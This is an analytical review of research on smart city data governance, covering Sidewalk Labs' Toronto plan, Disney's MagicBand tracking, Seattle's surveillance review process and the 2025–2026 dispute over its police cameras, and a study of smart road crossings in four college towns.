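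Frischmann and Selinger use "techno-social engineering" to mean the shaping of people by the technology around them, and they mostly apply it to how individuals form habits. Artyushina applies it to a district. Sidewalk Labs' 2017 bid described a "feedback loop" in which technology companies and behavioural scientists would learn to predict and influence behaviour. The 2019 plan included waste bins that would charge each household according to what it threw away. In the Yellow Book, a leaked internal document that went much further, residents would earn rewards for sharing data, their digital reputation would become a "new currency for community co-operation", and anyone who opted out would lose certain services. Artyushina argues that automated rules like these are meant to produce compliant, easily controlled residents.

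She also argues that the code could have weakened ties between residents. If the owner can turn a park into a shopping mall whenever the data predict a rise in land value, residents may lose the places where they meet, and their neighbours too if homes keep being converted to other uses. Sidewalk Labs did plan for quick changes, with interior walls that builders could clip into place. Residents must be able to organise to govern a commons, so on this view the code would have undermined the community that the five new bodies were supposed to represent.

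The first argument has better evidence, but the Yellow Book explored ways of making money from the project and did not commit the company to any of them. Many towns also already charge for rubbish by the bag without turning residents into compliant subjects. The threat to cut off services is more worrying, because it would punish people for refusing to be watched. The second argument depends on how often buildings would have changed use, and Artyushina gives no figure. She writes that it is "safe to assume" residents would soon have traded their banking information for cheaper electricity. Nobody ever lived in the district, so her evidence about the company's plans cannot show how they would have affected people.

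People did act together against the project. #BlockSidewalk campaigned, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government. But they organised in a city under ordinary rules, so their example is weak evidence of whether residents of the finished district could have done the same.

### Why the project ended

Artyushina argues that the project was bound to fail because its leaders put the company's profits before everything else. Sidewalk Labs blamed the financial uncertainty of the pandemic. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with what happened in October 2019.

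That month Waterfront Toronto confined the project to the 12 acres of Quayside. It told Sidewalk Labs in a letter, *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), that there was no need for a Public Administrator. Sidewalk Labs also had to give up the Urban Data Trust and stop using the term "urban data". Joe Cressy, a city councillor on Waterfront Toronto's board, said that abandoning the trust put responsibility on government, "where it ought to be", according to The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*.

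The financial terms also changed. Sidewalk Labs had offered the public sector a ten-year, 10 percent share of its profits from technology tested in the district. Under the new terms the public share would depend on worldwide net revenue, according to Waterfront Toronto's *Overview of realignment of MIDP threshold issue resolution*. The board then voted unanimously to continue to a formal evaluation, Global News reported.

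Sidewalk Labs gave up much of what Artyushina criticises about six months before it left, yet it stayed in the project at the time, so it is difficult to call the failure inevitable. It may have accepted the cuts because Waterfront Toronto left open a later expansion if Quayside went well. The smaller deal may also have given Alphabet less reason to wait out a pandemic. Waterfront Toronto, a public body, had still managed to refuse the company's system of government while negotiating about the buildings.

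Artyushina also writes that the outcome-based code survived as Replica, a planning tool that Kansas City and Portland tried after the Toronto project ended. This appears to be a mistake. Replica began as "Model Lab", became a separate company in March 2019 and had worked with both cities by that September, according to VentureBeat's *Sidewalk Labs spins out Replica to help city planners create virtual populations* (2019). It combines phone location data with census figures to simulate how people travel. OPB reported that its makers planned a model of Portland with 2.3 million virtual residents. The 2018 announcement that Artyushina cites also concerned travel, judging by Brasuell's summary in *Replica, a New Tool from Sidewalk Labs, Takes Trip Data* (2018). Such a model can help planners study traffic, but it does not set noise limits or fine anyone. Both cities later rejected Replica, reportedly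 over privacy and transparency, but this does not show how the outcome-based code would have worked.

In 2021 Toronto issued a Digital Infrastructure Plan. Artyushina reports that city departments buying from smart city vendors must now give priority to open-source products and to technology that city staff can maintain. This should make it easier to change vendors. However, she describes the requirement as applying to city departments, and Sidewalk Labs' contract was with Waterfront Toronto, which is not a city department.

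### Disney World, where the sensors already work

A private company already runs a large space full of sensors at Walt Disney World in Florida. Many visitors wear a MagicBand, a wristband with a radio chip that opens their hotel room, admits them to the parks, holds their ride reservations and pays for meals. Some scanners require visitors to touch the band to them, while others detect it as visitors walk past. The bands, together with Disney's apps and cameras, let the company record which rides people take, what they buy and how long they browse in the shops.

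In *Technofuturism in Play*, Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2023) studied what visitors to Disney's parks think of tracking and personalised service. They examined Disney's privacy policy, documented the sensors in the parks, and analysed the tone of 12,506 posts from 112 blogs. Visitors were about as positive as Disney about personalised service. They disliked tracking, but bloggers were much less critical when they discussed the same technology without using the word "tracking". Some in effect wanted better tracking, complaining that Disney had failed to link a ride photo to their account.

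The study suggests several reasons why visitors accept the monitoring. Disney introduced it gradually. The MagicBand started as a ticket and ride pass and later became a room key, a means of payment and a way to locate people. Many of the sensors are out of sight. The system can also be useful, as when an employee scanned the band of a lost five-year-old and found her parents within minutes. Refusing is inconvenient. Visitors can show photo identification instead of giving a fingerprint, or carry a card instead of a band, but they then lose access to some services, and many employees do not know the procedure.

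The Disney study is better evidence of techno-social engineering than anything from Toronto, because Disney's system exists and people use it. But it does not show that Disney changed anyone's attitude to privacy. People who write blogs about Disney probably trusted the company to begin with, and the study did not follow individuals over time.

Some visitors were also less compliant than one would expect from Artyushina's account. They pooled their own records of waiting times because Disney's estimates were often too low, and they exchanged tips on booking extra ride passes and avoiding observation. They were able to act collectively in a closely monitored space, but this was easy because nobody's home was at stake.

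Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider warn cities not to copy Disney, whose visitors choose to come and soon go home, but recommend its habit of asking customers what they think and responding. As one example, they say Disney withdrew a shopping app because people found it creepy, though elsewhere in the chapter they present that reason only as bloggers' speculation. Disney has a commercial reason to listen, because unhappy visitors may not return. Quayside's future residents would have found it much harder to leave, and people walking through the district would not have been customers at all.

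Whitt proposes that such people be represented by data trusts or "digital fiduciaries", organisations with a duty to serve a person's interests, and by personal AI agents that could deal with a city's sensors directly. Sidewalk Labs had taken a small step in this direction. It began with street signs about data collection, treating anyone who stayed as having consented, and in its last months in Toronto it tested a chatbot that could answer questions about nearby devices. Whitt's proposal partly describes his own company's model, and he admits that nobody has yet shown that digital fiduciaries would be viable on a large scale. An agent's objection to a camera also achieves nothing unless the camera's operator has to respect it, and Whitt accepts that governments may need to help create that obligation.

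## Seattle and the questions a city should ask before it buys

A city department in Seattle must explain a surveillance technology to the public and get the council's approval before buying it. The editors treat Seattle as an exception among their cases, most of which fell short on openness, as Toronto did over the financial terms of its deal with Sidewalk Labs. *The Challenge for Cities of Governing Spatial Data Privacy* (Sun and Whittington, 2023) describes how Seattle arrived at these rules. Sun and Whittington mapped the city's laws, privacy reports and review procedures onto the framework, and added counts of reviews and public meetings and two surveys of residents, but they report no interviews. Whittington was also the first author of a 2015 study of the city's data practices in which the city took part, so the chapter isn't quite an outsider's assessment.

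### What location data can cost

Sun and Whittington combine the framework with transaction cost economics, which studies the effort of making and enforcing a deal, apart from its price. A city without standard terms for data has to negotiate new ones with each company. The 2015 study found that eighteen of Seattle's vendor agreements varied widely on privacy and security, and the city has since drafted model contracts. Residents face transaction costs too. In Britain, a researcher named Spiller tried to get footage of himself from seventeen cameras. He wrote 37 letters, made 31 phone calls and spent £60, and some operators refused or never replied.

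The deal can also harm people who had no part in it. If a data broker combines two city datasets, identifies the people in them and sells the result, the broker profits and the residents are harmed. Location data make people easy to identify. In a study of number plates recorded on highways in Guangzhou, China, five records were enough to single out about 90 percent of individuals, even when the times were accurate only to half a day. The harm also lasts, because people cannot change their homes and daily routes as easily as a password.

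Seattle's privacy rules address the risk that one careless department among the city's 28 will share too much and expose people whom the others have protected. Philadelphia had the opposite problem, because its departments saved themselves effort by sharing too little.

### How the rules work

In 2013 Seattle's police began installing cameras and a wireless network that could track phones downtown. Residents objected, and the city switched the network off. In February 2015 the council unanimously adopted privacy principles that require departments to tell people about data collection, collect only what they need, and delete or de-identify the data on a schedule. The city hired a chief privacy officer that year, and by March 2017, 92 percent of its 12,000 employees had taken privacy training.

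Since 2016 every new project has had to go through a privacy review:

1. The project manager fills in a web form saying whether the data include personal information. If they do not, and the technology is not surveillance, the review ends.
2. Otherwise a longer form asks how sensitive the data are, why the department needs them, how long it will keep them and what the vendor may do with them.
3. For riskier projects, the department and the privacy office write a privacy impact assessment, which recommends changes.

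Much depends on the manager's first answer, since a mistake there can end the review.

A separate surveillance ordinance covers technologies whose main purpose is to track or analyse people in ways that harm civil liberties. The department writes a surveillance impact report, an advisory Community Surveillance Working Group assesses the effect on civil liberties, and the council votes.

Between late 2017 and early 2021, the city screened 912 technologies and classed eight as surveillance, six of them in the police department. Sun and Whittington see this as efficient, because staff can concentrate on the few that matter. But an overly narrow definition would produce the same numbers, and they report no check on the other 904. The definition clearly affects the city's master list of surveillance technologies, which the city cut from 28 to 12 in September 2024, partly because it had retired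 some and partly because staff had reapplied the criteria, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025).

The chapter's evidence of public engagement is weaker. The share of surveyed residents with privacy concerns rose from 32 percent in 2013 to 70 percent in 2018, but the question was about high-speed internet, not the city. The city held seven public meetings on privacy and surveillance in 2018, eleven in 2019 and seven in 2020, but these counts don't show whether anyone's comments changed a decision. Sun and Whittington acknowledge that the programme was too new for them to judge its long-term results. They also identify a gap that the city cannot close by itself, because Washington's Public Records Act requires it to release most records on request. It receives more than 12,000 requests a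 year.

### The police cameras in 2025 and 2026

Seattle still screens the technology it buys. In the second quarter of 2026, its privacy office received 105 requests for review and found one new surveillance technology, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). The police department's street cameras have been a much harder test of the screening process.

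The police wanted the cameras along with software for a Real-Time Crime Center, which combines video and other data for staff to watch. According to a City of Seattle ordinance, the department wrote its impact report on the software and the Working Group reviewed it. The council approved both technologies in October 2024.

In September 2025 the council voted 7–2 to extend the cameras to three more areas and to connect the transportation department's traffic cameras to the centre. Seattle Information Technology recorded that the Community Police Commission and the city's Office for Civil Rights had raised concerns. The city treated the changes as a "material update" to already approved technologies, so the Working Group did not have to assess civil liberties again. The transportation department had 362 cameras, which it used to time signals and manage incidents. Opening them to the police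 changes their purpose, yet it required less community review than the original purchase.

Mayor Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance, paused the expansion in March 2026 until the city had completed a privacy audit (City of Seattle, 2026). Before New York University's Policing Project finished that audit, two of the city's own watchdogs reported that the centre was streaming some traffic cameras without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data (Sundberg, *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The inspector general also concluded that the police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider" private cameras when they prepared and approved the impact reports (Through the Static, *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails*, 2026). This is a serious failure because the council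 relies on those reports when it votes.

In November, the university's auditors recommended that police get a warrant before using the network to retrace someone's movements. They also wanted the city to fix AI searches that left no log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). They took no position on whether the centre should continue or grow, KIRO 7 reported in *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center* (2026).

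Supporters of the cameras point to the cases police have solved. The centre had helped solve at least 561 violent crime cases by the end of February 2026, according to the Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified* (2026). But that number does not show how many police would have solved anyway.

Wilson restarted the expansion the day after the audit came out. She described it as part of making Seattle "the safest big city in the country", according to Barnett in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*. Sundberg (2026) noted in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* that the auditors had not examined cybersecurity. The city planned to spend the next several months working on the audit's recommendations, including rules on how long police may keep video and who may see it, according to KIRO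 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). KIRO 7 reported in *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026) that by 14 November the council was considering legislation to restrict the rollout.

Seattle's residents know a lot about their police cameras, including facts that embarrass the city. Before the city switched the cameras on, the rules did much less to settle how the police could use them.

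### Superficial and deep transparency

Bloomington, Indiana, a university city of about 85,000 people, shows how a city can publish a lot of data and still explain little about its decisions. Anjanette Raymond and Inna Kouper studied its open data portal, B-Clear, which held 219 datasets in June 2021. One listed 28,739 rental properties with the owners' names and addresses, and anyone could download it without registering. The form owners had to fill in did not say that this information would be published. Raymond and Kouper found no way for owners to object, and could not find out who decided what went on the portal. In 2018 the city had put the exact addresses of overdose victims on a map, and removed them only after an outcry.

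Frischmann and colleagues use such cases to distinguish superficial from deep transparency. A city is superficially transparent if it publishes datasets without considering whether or how people will use them. A deeply transparent city also discloses how it makes decisions, why it wants a project, how it will collect data and what it plans to do with the data. They place Bloomington between the two, because its commitment was sincere, and regard Seattle as closer to deep transparency.

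The distinction is useful because residents can learn more about the city's power over them from a single impact report on a police camera than from hundreds of datasets. But the report has to be complete, and Seattle's reports did not adequately address private cameras. Even a complete report does not give residents a vote, and Frischmann and colleagues accept that transparency may be necessary but not sufficient.

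### Questions in place of principles

Chapter 10, by Sanfilippo and Frischmann, lists questions for cities to answer before they invest in a technology. They don't adapt Ostrom's design principles because, they argue, data differ too much from fish or water, and the evidence from cities is still too sparse and too local to support new principles. They also think that enthusiasm for smart technology leads officials to assume that suitable rules already exist, and that a question can expose this assumption where a general principle might not.

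Their list has 23 entries, some of which overlap. They fall roughly into five groups:

| Group | What the city should ask |
|---|---|
| Need | Is there a genuine community problem? Which goals would the system serve? |
| Alternatives | Is the tool proven, or is the city relying on hype? What else could solve the problem, and how does it compare? |
| Data | What data would the system generate? Who could see them? Which other systems would it connect to, and might people later use it for something else? |
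| Power | Who decides, and who selected them? Who gains what intelligence, and for what purpose? Who bears the harm? |
| Evaluation | What should the system achieve, by when, and on what measure? Which of the opponents' concerns are legitimate? |

Seattle's traffic cameras show why the question about later uses matters. Chapter 10 gives a similar example, in which a city installs cameras to charge drivers for congestion and the police then use them for surveillance. The chapter's praise for Seattle looks less sound now. Sanfilippo and Frischmann wrote that the city's public comment periods "ensure" that planning will be well received, but the dispute over the police cameras contradicts that.

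The city decides how to answer, which allows for local preferences, but a city could answer all 23 questions honestly and still buy a harmful system.

### Two ways to count parked cars

Sanfilippo and Frischmann argue that officials too often treat a technology as a self-contained purchase. A car park operator who wants to know how many spaces are free can put a weight sensor in each space, as Disney does, or install cameras. Either lets the operator raise prices as the car park fills, but cameras also record what kind of car has arrived.

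Suppose, with invented figures, that a car park has 100 spaces and charges $2 an hour until 80 are full, then $5. Ninety are full when an old hatchback and a new luxury car arrive. The hatchback's driver would pay at most $3 an hour, and the luxury car's driver at most $12. With weight sensors, both drivers would be charged $5, so the hatchback would leave and the operator would earn $5 an hour from the luxury car. With cameras, the operator could charge the hatchback $3 and the luxury car $10, earning $13 an hour from the two.

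This might be fair when there are enough spaces, because the poorer driver gets one and the richer driver pays more. But if only one space were left, the operator would earn more by keeping it for the luxury car. Sanfilippo and Frischmann want a city to see that it is choosing a pricing policy when it picks a sensor, though they do not say which policy it should choose. Weight sensors alone give the operator no way to charge by apparent wealth, whereas a city that buys cameras may need a rule against doing so and someone to enforce it. Even with weight sensors, a payment app that asks for a number plate could give the operator the same information as a camera.

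### Slow governance in four college towns

Sanfilippo and Frischmann (2023), in *Slow-governance in smart cities*, applied their questions to road crossings near four American universities. The crossings used sensors, cameras or adaptive signals, mainly to protect pedestrians. The researchers analysed 253 documents and 62 news articles from a fifteen-year period, starting with the framework's categories and adding new ones as themes emerged.

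| University and town | Planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, in Madison | More than a decade of surveys, town halls and referendums; seats for residents and students on a committee | High satisfaction; residents settled disagreements before construction |
| Princeton, in Princeton | Quick action after a series of accidents, then several rounds of public feedback | Early confusion, then fewer accidents; the town scaled back automated ticketing |
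| Texas A&M, in College Station | A research project that simulated the effects but gave residents little say | Traffic jams; researchers turned off some features |
| Maryland, in College Park | A research project with little public input | Pedestrians safer than expected, but drivers frustrated and taking detours |

Sanfilippo and Frischmann conclude that the projects did better where they met a local need and gave residents a voice. They call their approach "slow governance", in contrast to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

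The comparison supports listening to residents more clearly than it supports going slowly. Princeton acted fast, made mistakes and corrected them, and still counts as a success. Madison already had a strong walking culture and College Station a strong driving culture, so the same crossing might have been more popular in Madison however the city had planned it. The study also relies heavily on satisfaction. It counts College Park as a failure even though pedestrians there were safer than expected, and the city's published data did not show whether accidents had fallen.

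The study's main addition to chapter 10 is a moral standard based on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a just society must secure for everyone at some minimum level, including health, moving about safely, and taking part in political decisions. Using the expanded list of 29 questions, a city would ask which human rights a system upholds or may infringe, whether anyone has assessed its effects on those rights, and whether people can change its default settings. It would also ask how the technology shapes citizens' beliefs and behaviour, which makes Frischmann and Selinger's concern about techno-social engineering part of the purchasing decision.

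This partly answers the objection that the framework has no standard of its own. If a system pushes some people below the minimum, the approval of everyone else does not make it acceptable. But Sanfilippo and Frischmann also prefer capabilities to legal rights because communities can adapt them to local values, and a minimum that local opinion can lower offers little protection. This problem arises in their discussion of College Station. They defend the decision to turn features off on the grounds that the crossings had slowed traffic, disrupted buses and created new risks, and they ask what it mattered that "those few pedestrians" were safer. If safe movement is a basic entitlement, the safety of those pedestrians should carry considerable weight, however few they were.

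None of the four projects dealt with human rights in depth, so the study could not show whether the added questions would have changed a decision.

### Is it feasible, and does it slow innovation?

Chapter 10 answers the objection that thorough governance is impossible because nobody can foresee everything about a complex system. Sanfilippo and Frischmann reply that a city needs only to identify the factors that matter, so that it does not overlook one through ignorance. Seattle's screening of 912 technologies suggests that this is practical, at least for the early questions. The later ones take more work. The city took until 2024 to finish reviewing 28 surveillance technologies that were on its original list and already in use. Seattle Information Technology reported that departments are also struggling to collect data on whether surveillance affects some groups more than others, because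 they lack staff or because the tools do not record the necessary information.

The other objection is that these questions slow innovation. Sanfilippo and Frischmann call this "inherently flawed". They cite research that disputes a trade-off between privacy regulation and innovation, and argue that some friction is useful and that careful groundwork makes later decisions faster. The point about groundwork is plausible, since thirteen technologies that Seattle reviewed in the second quarter of 2026 either fell under existing impact reports or met an exemption. But Seattle's camera expansion also went faster because it built on earlier approvals, and it went without a community review as a result.

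In their reply, they also say too little about the harm that waiting can cause. The city of Madison began planning in 2007, and its smart crossings date from 2021. If the crossings prevent injuries, some people may have been hurt in the meantime. A delay is easier to justify for a camera network that could expose people's movements than for a warning light at a dangerous crossing, but the list of questions gives a city no way to decide how long to spend on each.

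The book does not test whether cities that ask these questions do better than cities that do not. The college-town study does not test this either, because it applied the questions to projects whose results were already visible. A fairer test would follow similar purchases in several cities, some of which used the questions and some of which did not, with measures of success chosen in advance.
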